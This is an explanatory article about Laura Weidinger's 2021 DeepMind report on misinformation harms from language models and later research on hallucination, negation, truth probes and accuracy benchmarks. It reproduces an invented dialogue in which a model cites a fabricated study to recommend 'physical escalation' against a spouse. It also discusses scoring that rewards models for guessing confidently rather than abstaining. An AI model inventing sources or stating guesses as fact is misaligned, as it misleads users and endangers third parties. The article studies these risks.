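# Laura Weidinger's analysis of misinformation harms from language models

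## The 2021 report and what it counts as misinformation harm

A language model is a computer system that assigns probabilities to sequences of words, and people can use it to generate text. The text is usually fluent, but some of it is false, and a person who believes a false answer may make a bad decision. Researchers call this kind of damage misinformation harm. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021) published an influential early analysis, *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, a report from DeepMind, Google's London-based AI laboratory. It describes 21 risks in six areas, one of which is misinformation.

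The 23 authors began work on the report in autumn 2020 and finished in summer 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT made language models widely known. DeepMind released it on 8 December 2021 with two technical papers, and announced all three in *Language modelling at scale* (Rae, Irving and Weidinger, 2021). One of the papers introduced Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The announcement includes a conversation in which Gopher gives wrong answers, without hedging, about the winner of the 2021 women's US Open and about French-speaking territories in South America.

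Laura Weidinger is the report's first and corresponding author. According to the biography for her later talk *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of AI systems*, she had worked in cognitive science and as a policy adviser at UK and EU level, and went on to lead research at Google DeepMind on evaluating ethics and safety. All her co-authors were also affiliated with DeepMind, and three had university affiliations as well. The team gathered candidate risks from research in fields such as AI ethics, linguistics and gender studies, from civil society groups and news reports, and from their own experience. Their classification reflects an insider perspective, which they acknowledge by calling it a starting point that needs expertise from outside the company.

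Weidinger and her colleagues do not discuss the benefits of language models, so the report cannot show whether the technology does more harm than good. They leave out harms from training a model, such as the working conditions of the people who label data, and risks that depend on a specific application. They also exclude capabilities they expected to be several years away and systems that combine language with vision or robotics.

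### How a language model generates text

Developers train a language model on a very large body of text, much of it from the web. The model learns to give each possible next word a probability, based on the words that come before it. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of a whole sequence, as in the formula that Weidinger and colleagues set out:

p(w) = p(w₁) · p(w₂ | w₁) · … · p(w_T | w₁, …, w_T₋₁)

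Here w is a sequence of T words, and the vertical bar means "given". The model calculates the likelihood of "birds can fly" by multiplying the probability of "birds" at the start, the probability of "can" after "birds", and the probability of "fly" after "birds can". During training, an algorithm repeatedly takes a batch of real text and adjusts the parameters to make that text more likely.

At this point the model has produced only a set of probabilities for the next word. To generate text, a separate procedure uses them to pick a word and adds it to the sequence, then the model computes new probabilities and the cycle repeats. Always picking the most probable word often gives poor results, so developers usually add some randomness, which is why the same question can get different answers. In a chatbot, the user's question forms the beginning of the sequence and the model continues it. Nothing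 in the basic procedure checks whether the finished sentence is true, and this is the core of Weidinger and her colleagues' explanation for false output.

### The borders of the category

The six risk areas are discrimination, exclusion and toxicity; information hazards; misinformation harms; malicious uses; human-computer interaction harms; and automation, access and environmental harms. Weidinger and colleagues define misinformation harms as those that arise when a model assigns high probability to false, misleading, nonsensical or poor-quality information. These harms range from one person's mistaken belief, to injury or financial loss, to a loss of trust across a society.

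The report distinguishes misinformation from disinformation, which is false information that someone creates to mislead, and classifies disinformation under malicious uses. Its example is a user who asks for an article accusing the vice president of running a child pornography ring, and a model that writes it. The same false sentence could in principle fall into either category, depending on whether someone meant to deceive with it. The distinction matters in practice because limiting and monitoring access may stop a propagandist but does little for an honest user who gets a wrong answer.

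Misinformation also differs from information hazards, which are true information that can cause harm, such as a private address or a security weakness at NASA. This distinction is less clear than the one based on intent. Weidinger and her co-authors consider a model that truthfully answers a question about methods of suicide when it should have pointed to a helpline, and they call the output "correct but poor". They discuss it under information hazards, but their definition of misinformation includes information of poor quality, so an accurate answer that leaves out what the user needed could fit either category.

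### Three risks and their invented dialogues

Within misinformation the authors distinguish three risks, and they illustrate each with a short fictitious dialogue.

The most general risk is that a model spreads false or misleading information. In the report's example dialogue, a user asks how traffic rules differ between the UK and India. The model answers that cars drive on the left in India and on the right in the UK, which is correct about India but wrong about the UK. Weidinger and colleagues count the false belief as a harm even before anyone acts on it, because it threatens the user's autonomy. They suggest calling this "deception", though nobody intended to deceive. A wrong answer can also add to polarisation by making a person more confident in an unsupported opinion. They exclude plain nonsense because it is unlikely to make anyone believe something false.

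Material harm is the next risk, and Weidinger and her coauthors worry most about medicine and law. In one example, a user reports a sudden headache, faintness, nausea and double vision, and asks whether their health is at risk. The model replies that they are probably just hungover. According to a note under the dialogue, these are symptoms of an aneurysm and call for emergency care. The reply is hedged and might be right for some people with a headache, but it is dangerous because it reassures the user and doesn't advise them to get help. Weidinger and her coauthors say explicitly that information need not be strictly false to produce a harmful belief. Their other examples are wrong drug dosages and wrong advice about which drugs or weapons a person may legally own. The traffic rules example also appears here because a driver who trusts the wrong answer may crash, so which risk applies depends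 on the consequence rather than the subject of the question.

The remaining risk is that a model leads a user to do something unethical or illegal. In one example, a user says that he and his wife never stop fighting, and asks what to do. The model cites invented "recent research", with an author's name and the year 2021, claiming that "physical escalation" helps in 65% of cases and leaves couples happier over five years. The user did not set out to hurt anyone, and the person in danger is his wife, who never used the model. Weidinger and her co-authors expect the problem to be worse where people treat the model as a trusted assistant or an authority.

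This last risk fits the category loosely. The dialogue counts as misinformation because it contains an invented study, but a model could recommend violence without stating any false fact and do much the same harm. The evidence that Weidinger and colleagues offer also concerns moral judgement more than factual accuracy. In tests, GPT-3, a large model that OpenAI released in 2020, did barely better than chance at matching virtues such as honesty to descriptions of actions.

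The report labels all three risks "observed" rather than "anticipated". It uses "observed" for a "well-documented problem" that needs a mitigation strategy, and "anticipated" for a risk that needs further analysis to establish how likely it is. The references support less than the label suggests. The report's table of evidence lists nine sources for false information in general, but only one each for material harm and for unethical or illegal acts. The first is a news report about medical practitioners who tried out a GPT-3 chatbot on a fictitious patient, and the second is the study of moral judgement. Neither documents a person who came to harm. "Observed" is best read as describing what models had been seen to produce, because in 2021 the claim that these outputs injured people was still largely an inference.

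### Truth, majority opinion and missing accounts

Weidinger and colleagues mostly treat truth as what they call "facticity", the extent to which a model's predictions correspond to facts in the world. They acknowledge that some philosophers reject the idea of an objective truth to be discovered. They also note that "ground truth" in machine learning usually means agreement with a reference dataset, such as a set of questions with answers that people have labelled. If a labelled answer is mistaken or out of date, a model that reproduces it will score as correct while misinforming its user. Weidinger and colleagues do not settle how theories of truth should apply to language models.

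Judging a statement by whether it matches the facts works well for traffic rules. It also explains how a model with fixed training data can become wrong as the world changes. Weidinger and her coauthors compare this to a model that preserves the social values of one period.

Weidinger and her colleagues also worry that a model may present a commonly held view as true and so further marginalize minority views. They call this a special case of misinformation. They give no example dialogue for it, but they refer the reader to their discussion of exclusionary norms, where a model defines a family as a man and a woman who marry and have children. Many people would accept that definition, but the model is wrong to present one view as fact. A test that checks answers against a list of correct ones could easily miss this error, especially if the people who wrote the list share the majority's view.

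Weidinger and her co-authors also worry about accounts that are scarce in the training data, because a model tends to favour what appears often, whether or not it is correct. In tests they cite, GPT-3 often answered "America" when the right answer was something rare, such as the Namibian town of Keetmanshoop. They expect models to assign a higher likelihood to the prominent version of a historical event than to a less common version, even where the less common one is accurate. A version may be rare because people passed it on by word of mouth or wrote it in a language with few readers, or because a censor removed it. The authors fear that a minority's experience could disappear from view where powerful groups have long suppressed its account of events.

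Unlike the point about majority opinion, this one is compatible with the view that truth is correspondence to the facts. If the rare account is correct, a model that repeats the common account is wrong. The practical difficulty is that someone has to know the rare account to notice the error.

### What changed in 2022

*Taxonomy of risks posed by language models* (Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, 2022) appeared in June 2022 at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. On her research page, *Selected Research*, Weidinger describes it as the peer-reviewed, abbreviated version of the 2021 report. It keeps six risk areas but reduces the misinformation risks from three to two. The risk that a model encourages unethical acts gets only two sentences under material harm, one stating the risk and one giving the evidence for it. The paper omits the report's dialogues, including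 the one about marital violence. The merger is sensible because the risk of encouraging unethical acts had fitted only loosely under misinformation, but it makes the danger to third parties harder to see.

The new text also states that misinformation arises "without malicious intent of the user". Previously, readers had to infer this condition from the definition of disinformation in another chapter. The section on misinformation still includes the concern about majority opinion, but no longer includes the passage about under-represented historical accounts.

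Later classifications have kept the division by intent. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, started from the 2022 paper's categories when developing their own. By the March 2026 edition, they had collected 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks. Among the entries on false or misleading information, 87% name an AI system as the cause and only 9% describe the harm as intentional. Among those on disinformation, which the repository groups with surveillance and influence at scale, 72% name humans as the cause and 89% describe the harm as intentional. These figures give the distinction some support, but the repository's categories descend from Weidinger's and so had the distinction built in. About a third of the entries on false information also leave intent unclear.

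The most practical addition in 2022 was a list of mitigations for each observed risk, whereas the 2021 report had mostly discussed remedies in a general chapter. Weidinger and colleagues list several mitigations for misinformation, including larger models (though they doubt that size alone will be enough), careful release, in-text references for a model's statements, retrieval (looking up documents while answering), models that keep learning as the world changes, and work on norms and institutions concerned with truth. They add that developers could make a model return a blank response on sensitive subjects such as medicine. A blank response would have avoided falsely reassuring the user with the headache, but it would not have told them to call an ambulance.

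Most of these remedies change one model at a time, and in the 2021 report Weidinger and colleagues argue that this cannot be enough for misinformation. They say a product designer alone can fix a chatbot whose persona reinforces a stereotype of submissive women, but the damage from false information also depends on the society in which people use the model and on how well public debate withstands falsehoods from any source. They therefore call for policy-makers, civil society and others to act together with developers. They still assign much of the responsibility to the companies that trained the models, because few outsiders had access to the underlying models in 2021 and those companies often built the products too.

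Weidinger and her co-authors say little about what policy-makers should do, beyond a general mention of regulatory frameworks and guidelines. Their clearest example of a question for the wider public is how accurate a model must be before anyone deploys it. They want a broad range of people to help set that threshold, and they want it to be stricter where the stakes are higher. They accept that for some uses no language model may be able to meet it.

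## Why a model trained on likelihood states falsehoods

In 2021, Weidinger and colleagues gave several reasons why a likely sentence may be false, supporting them mostly with invented examples. Researchers have since tested these reasons and found another cause of false statements in the way developers score models.

### Fiction, jokes and errors in the training text

Web text contains many sentences that nobody meant as fact. Weidinger and her co-authors give the examples "dragons live behind this mountain range" and "his legs are as short as his memory". The web also contains honest mistakes and deliberate disinformation. A model trained to reproduce this text will assign some probability to all such sentences. This does no harm when the model is writing a fairy tale, but it can lead to false answers when the model is asked about science. According to Weidinger and her colleagues, the models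 of 2021 did not reliably distinguish between these contexts.

Next-word training can teach a model to tell true statements from false ones to some degree, because false statements tend to occur together. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, give the example of a text that calls the moon landing a hoax. The text may well go on to claim that the Earth is flat, so a model that detects the first falsehood can better predict the second. In 2,913 news articles, they found that two events from the same article were both labelled false about twice as often as expected by chance. This evidence is indirect because the labels record whether an event happened, and an accurate article can report that something did not happen.

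Their test of Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, is more direct. After two false sentences, the model assigned the correct ending of the next sentence about 4.5 times less probability than after true ones. This sensitivity may help keep fiction out of a science answer, but it also means that false claims in a user's question can make a false answer more likely.

### False sentences from true ones

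A language model could still state falsehoods even if every error were removed from its training text. Weidinger and colleagues imagine a model trained on "Leila owns a car" and "Max owns a cat". It may give a reasonable probability to "Leila owns a cat", although neither sentence shows whether she does, because the model has to recombine words in this way to write any new sentence.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, turned this idea into a theorem. Three of the four authors have worked at OpenAI, and they released a first version in September 2025 as *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. A hallucination, in their usage, is a plausible falsehood that a model states with confidence. They assume training text with no errors and ask how often a model must still generate false text. Their method is to compare generating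 text with the task of judging whether a given text is valid:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the probability that the model generates a text containing an error. V is the set of valid texts, E is the set of plausible texts with errors, and |V|/|E| is the ratio of their sizes. The misclassification rate is the share of texts labeled wrongly in an imagined test. Half the texts in the test come from the error-free training distribution, and half are picked at random from E. A text is labeled "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. The last term, δ, is the difference between how often texts above that threshold occur in the training distribution and how often the model generates them.

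The proof deals with two kinds of misclassification. In the first, the model gives an erroneous text a probability above 1/|E|. That text makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so it adds at least twice as much to the error rate as to the misclassification rate. In the second, valid texts fall below the threshold. If δ is small, the model must generate texts from below the threshold about as often as they occur in the training distribution. Valid texts can account for only a small share of this output, because there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest must be errors.

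Birthdays are the clearest case, since no pattern links a name to a date and each person has 364 wrong dates for one right one. Kalai and colleagues estimate how many birthdays a model will lack with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. The share of facts that appear exactly once in a sample approximates the chance that the next fact is not in the sample. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, the model should therefore give a wrong date for at least about 20% of birthdays. The exact bound is a little lower because it subtracts 2/364, since "I don't know" counts as a second valid answer, and a sampling term of (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for N training examples. With a billion examples and no calibration error (δ = 0), the bound is just under 19%.

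The number of birthdays that appear once in the training data indicates how many others are missing from it. The model doesn't necessarily get these birthdays wrong, because it may have memorised them. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* presents a model that memorises every answer it has seen and guesses the rest. Its error rate almost equals the bound, so nobody could raise the bound by much.

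Country capitals appear many times in the training data. The share that appears exactly once is close to zero, so the bound allows an error rate of zero, and in practice models rarely get capitals wrong. But repetition does not guarantee accuracy. Books and articles usually appear in many places too, yet models have often invented references to them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause may be a poor fit between model and task. Their example is the trigram models of the 1980s, which predicted each word from the previous two. Such a model cannot reliably choose between "her mind" and "his mind" after "out of", however much text it is trained on.

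The argument depends on calibration, which means that a model's probabilities match how often its predictions come true. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days for which she predicts a 30% chance. In the theorem, δ measures how far a model is from a weak form of calibration. Pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict the next word, tends to make δ small. If the probabilities above the threshold were too high or too low as a group, rescaling them would improve the model's predictions, so training should already have corrected them. A model that answers every question with "I don't know" makes no errors, but this is consistent with the theorem because the model is badly calibrated. The bound therefore describes a model straight after pretraining, before developers train it further.

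Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested these relationships by training simple models, which predict each item from the one before, on 10,000 statements about films. False output rose from almost nothing to about 50% as the share of facts that appeared exactly once in the training data rose from 0 to 100%. They then trained a small neural network on invented biographies and repeated 5% of the examples near the end to make it overconfident about them, which reduced hallucination by about 40%. In two versions of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, late repetition increased hallucination, and early repetition reduced it by only 8–10%. The experiments support the theorem's account of rare facts better than they support repetition as a remedy.

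### Scoring that rewards guessing

Later training could in principle teach a model to abstain when it doesn't know a fact. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this, a cause that Weidinger and her co-authors do not mention. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so a random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of a point, while "I don't know" has none. Of ten influential benchmarks they examined, only one gave any credit for admitting uncertainty, and even there an abstention could score below an answer with factual errors.

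Results on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, show the effect. OpenAI's o4-mini ranks above GPT-5-mini on accuracy, with 20.6% of answers right compared with 16.0%. But o4-mini got 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 20.8% wrong because it abstained on most of the questions it didn't get right.

A penalty for wrong answers can make abstaining better than guessing. Suppose a correct answer scores 1 point, an abstention scores 0, and an error loses L points. An answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − (1 − p)L, which is above zero only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). For L = 3, this threshold is 3/4. A model with an 80% chance of being right should answer, because its expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, but at 60% the expected score is −0.6 and it should abstain. Without a penalty, the threshold is zero, so any guess that might be right is better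 than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the test question itself, which they call an open rubric.

They tried this on SimpleQA with four frontier models and a simple safeguard, in which the model answers each question twice and abstains if it judges that its answers disagree. The table gives the results when the questions did not mention scoring.

| Model | Accuracy without safeguard | Accuracy with safeguard | Score at L = 1 without safeguard | Score at L = 1 with safeguard |
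|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The safeguard reduced errors in all four models, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. Once the questions stated the penalty, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty tested, including zero. The result at zero is less impressive because the researchers used a different procedure there, which picked the better of the two answers instead of abstaining. Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, worse than if they had never answered, even though the questions stated the rules.

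The experiment shows that accuracy scores can make a useful safeguard look bad. It does not show how often developers have dropped one for that reason, or that new scoring would make released products more truthful. Kalai and colleagues also concede that ordinary users rarely say how sure they want a model to be.

They conclude that hallucination comes from training objectives and incentives "rather than an inherent LLM deficiency". The reason, according to OpenAI's blog post about the research, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), is that a model can abstain when it is uncertain. This is compatible with Weidinger and her colleagues' doubts about scale. Some questions are impossible to answer, so accuracy will stay below 100% at any model size, but a model that abstains on those questions makes no false statement. Abstaining also makes a model less helpful to the user, as GPT-5-mini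 gave no answer to 63% of the SimpleQA questions.

### Frequency and negation

How often a sentence occurs is a poor guide to whether it is true. Weidinger and colleagues give the example of "pigs fly", a false sentence that may be common in training text. A true sentence can also look almost identical to its false opposite, as with "birds can fly" and "birds cannot fly". They cite a 2020 study by Kassner and Schütze, which found that two early language models, ELMo and BERT, did not reliably distinguish such pairs.

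Much newer models still have trouble with negation. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, gave six open models prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", each with one right and one wrong candidate for the next word. Without the negation, the models favoured the right word 92–97% of the time. With it, they did so only 45–58% of the time. One failure was "An animal that cannot fly is a bird".

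The negation moved the models' probabilities towards the right answer in at least 95% of cases, though often not far enough. Zhou and colleagues traced the failure to components in the later layers that promote words commonly associated with the topic, such as "fly" for "bird". Disabling the later attention components, which carry information between words, raised accuracy to 64–69%.

Commercial models also have this problem. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) took questions that eight models had answered correctly and inserted a negation, as in "What is not the capital of Spain?". The models repeated the original answer, here Madrid, in 37–71% of cases. The rate was 52% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and about 40% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. The open models were more likely to repeat an answer the more confident they had been in it. These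 results show that a strong association can still override a small word that reverses the meaning. Few people ask questions like this, so the rates do not measure how often ordinary answers are false.

*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) summarises a 2023 study in which larger versions of older models were no better at negation, and sometimes worse, until developers trained them to follow instructions. The 2026 paper also reports that accuracy changes dramatically when the same negation appears as a prefix, such as "un-", instead of the word "not".

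### Time, place and speaker

Some sentences are true only at certain times, or only when certain people say them. Weidinger and colleagues give the examples "the sun is shining", "I like you" and "Obama is president". If the training text does not record who wrote such a sentence, where and when, a model cannot learn from that text when the sentence is true. They connect this to a deeper limit, which they take from a 2020 paper by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. A model trained only on text lacks grounding, a connection between language and the non-linguistic world it describes, so people should not expect its output to match what they know from physical experience. Weidinger and colleagues say this arguably sets a theoretical limit on what such models can achieve.

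The three examples do not require so strong a conclusion. They lack a date, a place or a speaker, which words can often supply. "Obama was president in 2012" is true whoever says it. News articles usually carry a date, and an application can give a model today's date or let it look up documents. These remedies work better for the example about the president than for "I like you", where the missing fact is how somebody feels.

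It also doesn't address Bender and Koller's argument, because a date is just more text. Training on images addresses that argument more directly, and the 2021 report excluded models that combine language with vision. But images do not remove the errors discussed here. Yoon and colleagues included questions about pictures, and GPT-5.6 Luna still repeated its original answer under negation in about 40% of those cases.

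### Truth and knowledge inside the model

Zhou and colleagues' experiment suggests that a model can contain information that its output does not reflect. Researchers look for such information with probes, small classifiers that they train to sort true statements from false ones using only the model's internal activity. Weidinger and her colleagues doubted that word patterns could reliably show whether a statement is true. If those patterns contained no information about truth, probes should be unable to tell true statements from false ones.

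Many language models learn to distinguish true from false statements, at least on simple facts. Ravfogel and colleagues used the internal activity of Llama 3 8B to separate true from false statements about which languages people speak, with over 95% accuracy. When they shifted that activity in the direction typical of true statements, correct answers tended to become more probable, even after misleading sentences. They also trained a tiny model on artificial text in which neighbouring statements were either all correct or all random. It memorised the facts within 1,000 training batches and began to separate true from false internally after about 7,500, although nobody had labelled any statement as either.

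These results weaken the claim that likelihood training cannot capture truth, but only if "true" is defined narrowly. In Ravfogel and colleagues' artificial text, the true answer is the one that appears most often with a given subject. A widespread misconception would count as true by that definition, so the problem with frequency remains. The grounding argument also still holds, because the model has learned what agrees with its training text, not what agrees with the world.

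Critics also question how robust the separation is. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered true and false statements with typos, unusual word order, negation and translation into French and Spanish. Probes that had worked almost perfectly on a set of simple statements got worse as the model assigned the wording a lower probability. Haller and colleagues trained new probes on the altered statements, so the probes' unfamiliarity with the wording does not explain the decline. The internal sign of truth is clearest for sentences that resemble the training text, which is close to what Weidinger and colleagues feared.

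There also doesn't seem to be one general sign of truth. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes trained on different tasks have little in common and do not carry over from one task to another. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that probes with only two categories often confidently label statements "true" or "false" when they are neither. Probes with more categories did much better, so some of the errors come from the probing method.

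Probes may often detect whether the model has a stored answer. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that internal states mainly reflect knowledge recall, not truthfulness. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) finds that signals of truthfulness follow different internal routes depending on whether the model has the relevant knowledge, and that the model's internal activity reveals which route is in use. Having a stored answer doesn't establish that the answer is true, but a model needs this kind of information to abstain.

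In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined why models answer unanswerable questions. They gave ten open models a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions, and compared the score of the likeliest word to begin an answer with that of the likeliest word to begin an abstention. The difference between the scores distinguished the two kinds of question well above chance in every model, but the answer word still scored higher for an average of 27% of unanswerable questions, with a range from 11% to 41%. Components in the earlier layers built up the tendency to answer, and later ones counteracted it too weakly. Adding a small classifier that read these components raised the rate of correct choices between answering and abstaining by 12.2 percentage points.

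Nguyen and colleagues call this a failure of control rather than of knowledge. Their result fits Kalai and colleagues' view that models could abstain more than they do, though it does not show that scoring caused the problem. Better abstention would help most with missing facts, such as a rarely mentioned birthday or whether Leila has a cat. It would help less with falsehoods that appear often in the training text, because the model may have learned them as firmly as true answers.

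## How far accuracy has improved, and the risk of relying on accurate models

Weidinger and her co-authors concluded in 2021, from the causes described above, that larger models would be "insufficient for fully resolving" the problem of false output. Their conclusion still allows for larger models to improve a great deal. Weidinger's team also cited evidence that size could make models worse.

### Size and truthfulness

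The evidence came from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans released in 2021. They chose questions that many people answer wrongly because of a common misconception, such as what happens to someone who eats watermelon seeds. The best model they tested answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people, and larger models generally did worse than smaller ones. A larger model fits its training text more closely, so it can also reproduce common mistakes more accurately. The result fits the argument that how often a claim appears is a poor guide to whether it is true, but the questions were designed to expose models' tendency to repeat misconceptions.

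A year later, Weidinger and colleagues reported that larger models do better "on balance" at questions with factual answers. They still found large models unreliable, particularly on common misconceptions and in common-sense and logical reasoning. They also made their conclusion slightly more cautious, now writing that size would "likely" be insufficient.

Later models can answer far more factual questions correctly. In *AA-Omniscience* (2025), Jackson, Keating and colleagues at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, tested 36 models on 6,000 questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Only an expert would be likely to know the answers, such as the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The models had no search tools and were instructed to answer only if they were confident. Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy,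 at 39%.

By late 2026 the highest accuracy had risen to 68%, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the results page for a revised version of the test. It rose even though the revised test was harder. Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that models had largely mastered, and models scored on average two points lower on the new version than on the old one.

It is hard to establish how much of this improvement comes from size, because developers also changed their data and training methods and rarely publish how large their models are. Artificial Analysis (2025) suggested that Grok 4 led in accuracy because of its scale, after Elon Musk said it had 3 trillion parameters, which would be more than ten times as many as Gopher has. Size seems to help a model store facts, but it explains less about whether the model declines to answer when it doesn't know. On the original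 version of the test, a very small model called MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate Artificial Analysis recorded, 1%. A model can reach such a rate by declining nearly every question it cannot answer, even if it can answer very few.

### What a hallucination rate measures

The hallucination rate in AA-Omniscience is not the share of questions that a model gets wrong. Jackson and colleagues sort responses into correct, partially correct, incorrect and not attempted. For the coal question, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. They then leave out the correct answers:

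hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (partially correct + incorrect + not attempted)

The rate shows how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. The test also has a net score, which is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered incorrectly. Any two of these figures are enough to work out how often a model is wrong across all questions. The table lists that result for five models, rounded. The first three were tested on the 2025 version and the last two on the 2026 version.

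| Model | Correct, share of all questions | Incorrect, share of all questions | Partial or no answer, share of all questions | Hallucination rate, share of responses that were not correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 22% | 64% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 33% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |

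Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy of any model on the 2026 version. It also gives nearly five times as many wrong answers as Gemini 4 Carbon, which has the highest net score (54). In 2025 the best net score was 4.8, and only three models scored above zero. Progress has therefore come from both more correct answers and less guessing, in proportions that vary by model.

The hallucination rate can mislead even readers who know the formula. Suppose two models each give 10 wrong answers to 100 questions, but one gets 80 right and the other 50. The model with 80 right answers has a hallucination rate of 50% and the other has a rate of 20%, even though users would see the same number of wrong answers from each. For this reason, Claude Fable 5.1 has a higher rate than Grok 4 despite giving far fewer wrong answers.

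Press reports often get the denominator of the hallucination rate wrong. A DeepLearning.AI news item, *independent ai testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, defines the rate as incorrect answers divided by all answers, then reports 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Under that definition, the model's correct and incorrect answers would add up to 142% of the total. The correct denominator is the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, which means it gave wrong answers to about 40% of all questions.

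Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports that the model has a hallucination rate of 4.2% "on factual questions". Artificial Analysis gives it a rate of 11%. Voss does not state a denominator, but 4.2% is close to the model's share of wrong answers across all questions, about 4.6%. It is also close to the 4% that Artificial Analysis lists for a different model, Gemini 4 Argon.

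None of these numbers measures how often a chatbot is wrong in ordinary use. The revised test has 3,000 private questions, and models get one attempt at each and no tools, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. Most people ask easier questions, and many chatbots can search the web. The scores are most useful for comparing what models have memorised and how well they recognise what they have not.

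### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

Accuracy on expert questions is also a poor guide to whether a model gets simple things right every time. Researchers at Google and Google DeepMind tested this in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), using 544 prompts that most people could answer. For one prompt, the model is given a picture of coffee mugs and has to count the ones in front that have no steam rising from them. The researchers grouped the prompts into sets of four closely related versions and ran 18 models on them repeatedly.

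The five best models answered 96–98% of prompts correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required consistent success across repeated tries and every version in a family of prompts, the same models passed 85.8% of families on average (range 80.5–92.4%). Some weaker models did far worse, and the lowest score among 12 representative models was 18.6%. All 12 solved at least 98.5% of the families when one success in several tries was enough, so most of the failures were on problems the model could sometimes solve.

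Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, identifies the top-scoring chatbot as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Rojas says it failed one in thirteen easy questions, but 7.6% is the share of question families it failed, and one wrong answer can fail a whole family. The share of individual answers that were wrong is much smaller.

The exam overstates how often models fail on easy questions in general. It was built only from starting prompts that at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 had failed at least once in four tries. Also, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, which the 2021 report excluded. The exam is better evidence that errors are hard to predict. A user who sees a model answer a question correctly cannot assume it will answer a slightly different version correctly, or even the same one again.

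### Retrieval, citations, updating and silence

The remedies that Weidinger and colleagues listed in 2022 deal with different causes of error, and each leaves some errors in place.

Retrieval gives a model information that it may not have memorised. The system turns a user's question into a search, fetches relevant passages from the web or a fixed collection, and adds them to the question before the model answers. Weidinger and colleagues cite WebGPT, an OpenAI model that gave better factual answers when it could search the internet and refer to what it found. Retrieval should help most with rare facts such as birthdays, because the retrieved passages contain the correct date.

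The search can still go wrong at each step. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model needs some knowledge to search well, since it may have to understand an acronym or a question's context to choose the right terms. A model that overestimates its own knowledge may not search at all. If the search returns a page with a mistake, the model may repeat it, and a widespread misconception is likely to appear on many pages. The model can also misread a correct page.

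A separate problem is that readers cannot tell from a fluent sentence whether it is true. Citations let them check, but only help those who follow the reference. The report's invented study on "physical escalation" shows that a model can make up the reference too. When a reference comes from retrieval, the document usually exists, but it may not support the sentence. Voss describes an October 2026 study by the firm First Page Sage, which found that citations were wrong more often than answers on the three lowest-ranked platforms. On such a platform, a reader who took a link as a sign of accuracy would be worse off than one who ignored it.

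When facts change, developers can train a model further on new text, or they can keep the model fixed and change the documents it retrieves. Weidinger and colleagues consider the second approach more manageable, because replacing a document is simpler than altering what a model has learned. AA-Omniscience hardly tests whether models keep up with such changes, as fewer than 2% of the questions in its original version depended on information that first became available in 2025.

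Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in 2026, tests it more directly. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put the same 22 questions to several leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to civic subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Staff scored the answers by hand. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central false claims behind the more sensitive questions. But chatbots sometimes presented old information as current or missed changes to a policy or figure.

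They also described rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they were UK-wide. Both errors fit Weidinger and colleagues' point about statements that are true only at a certain time or place, although adding a date or the words "in Scotland" would have corrected them. Twenty-two questions are too few to establish a general error rate, but repeating them daily revealed changes that a single test would have missed, such as one chatbot abandoning a coherent answer.

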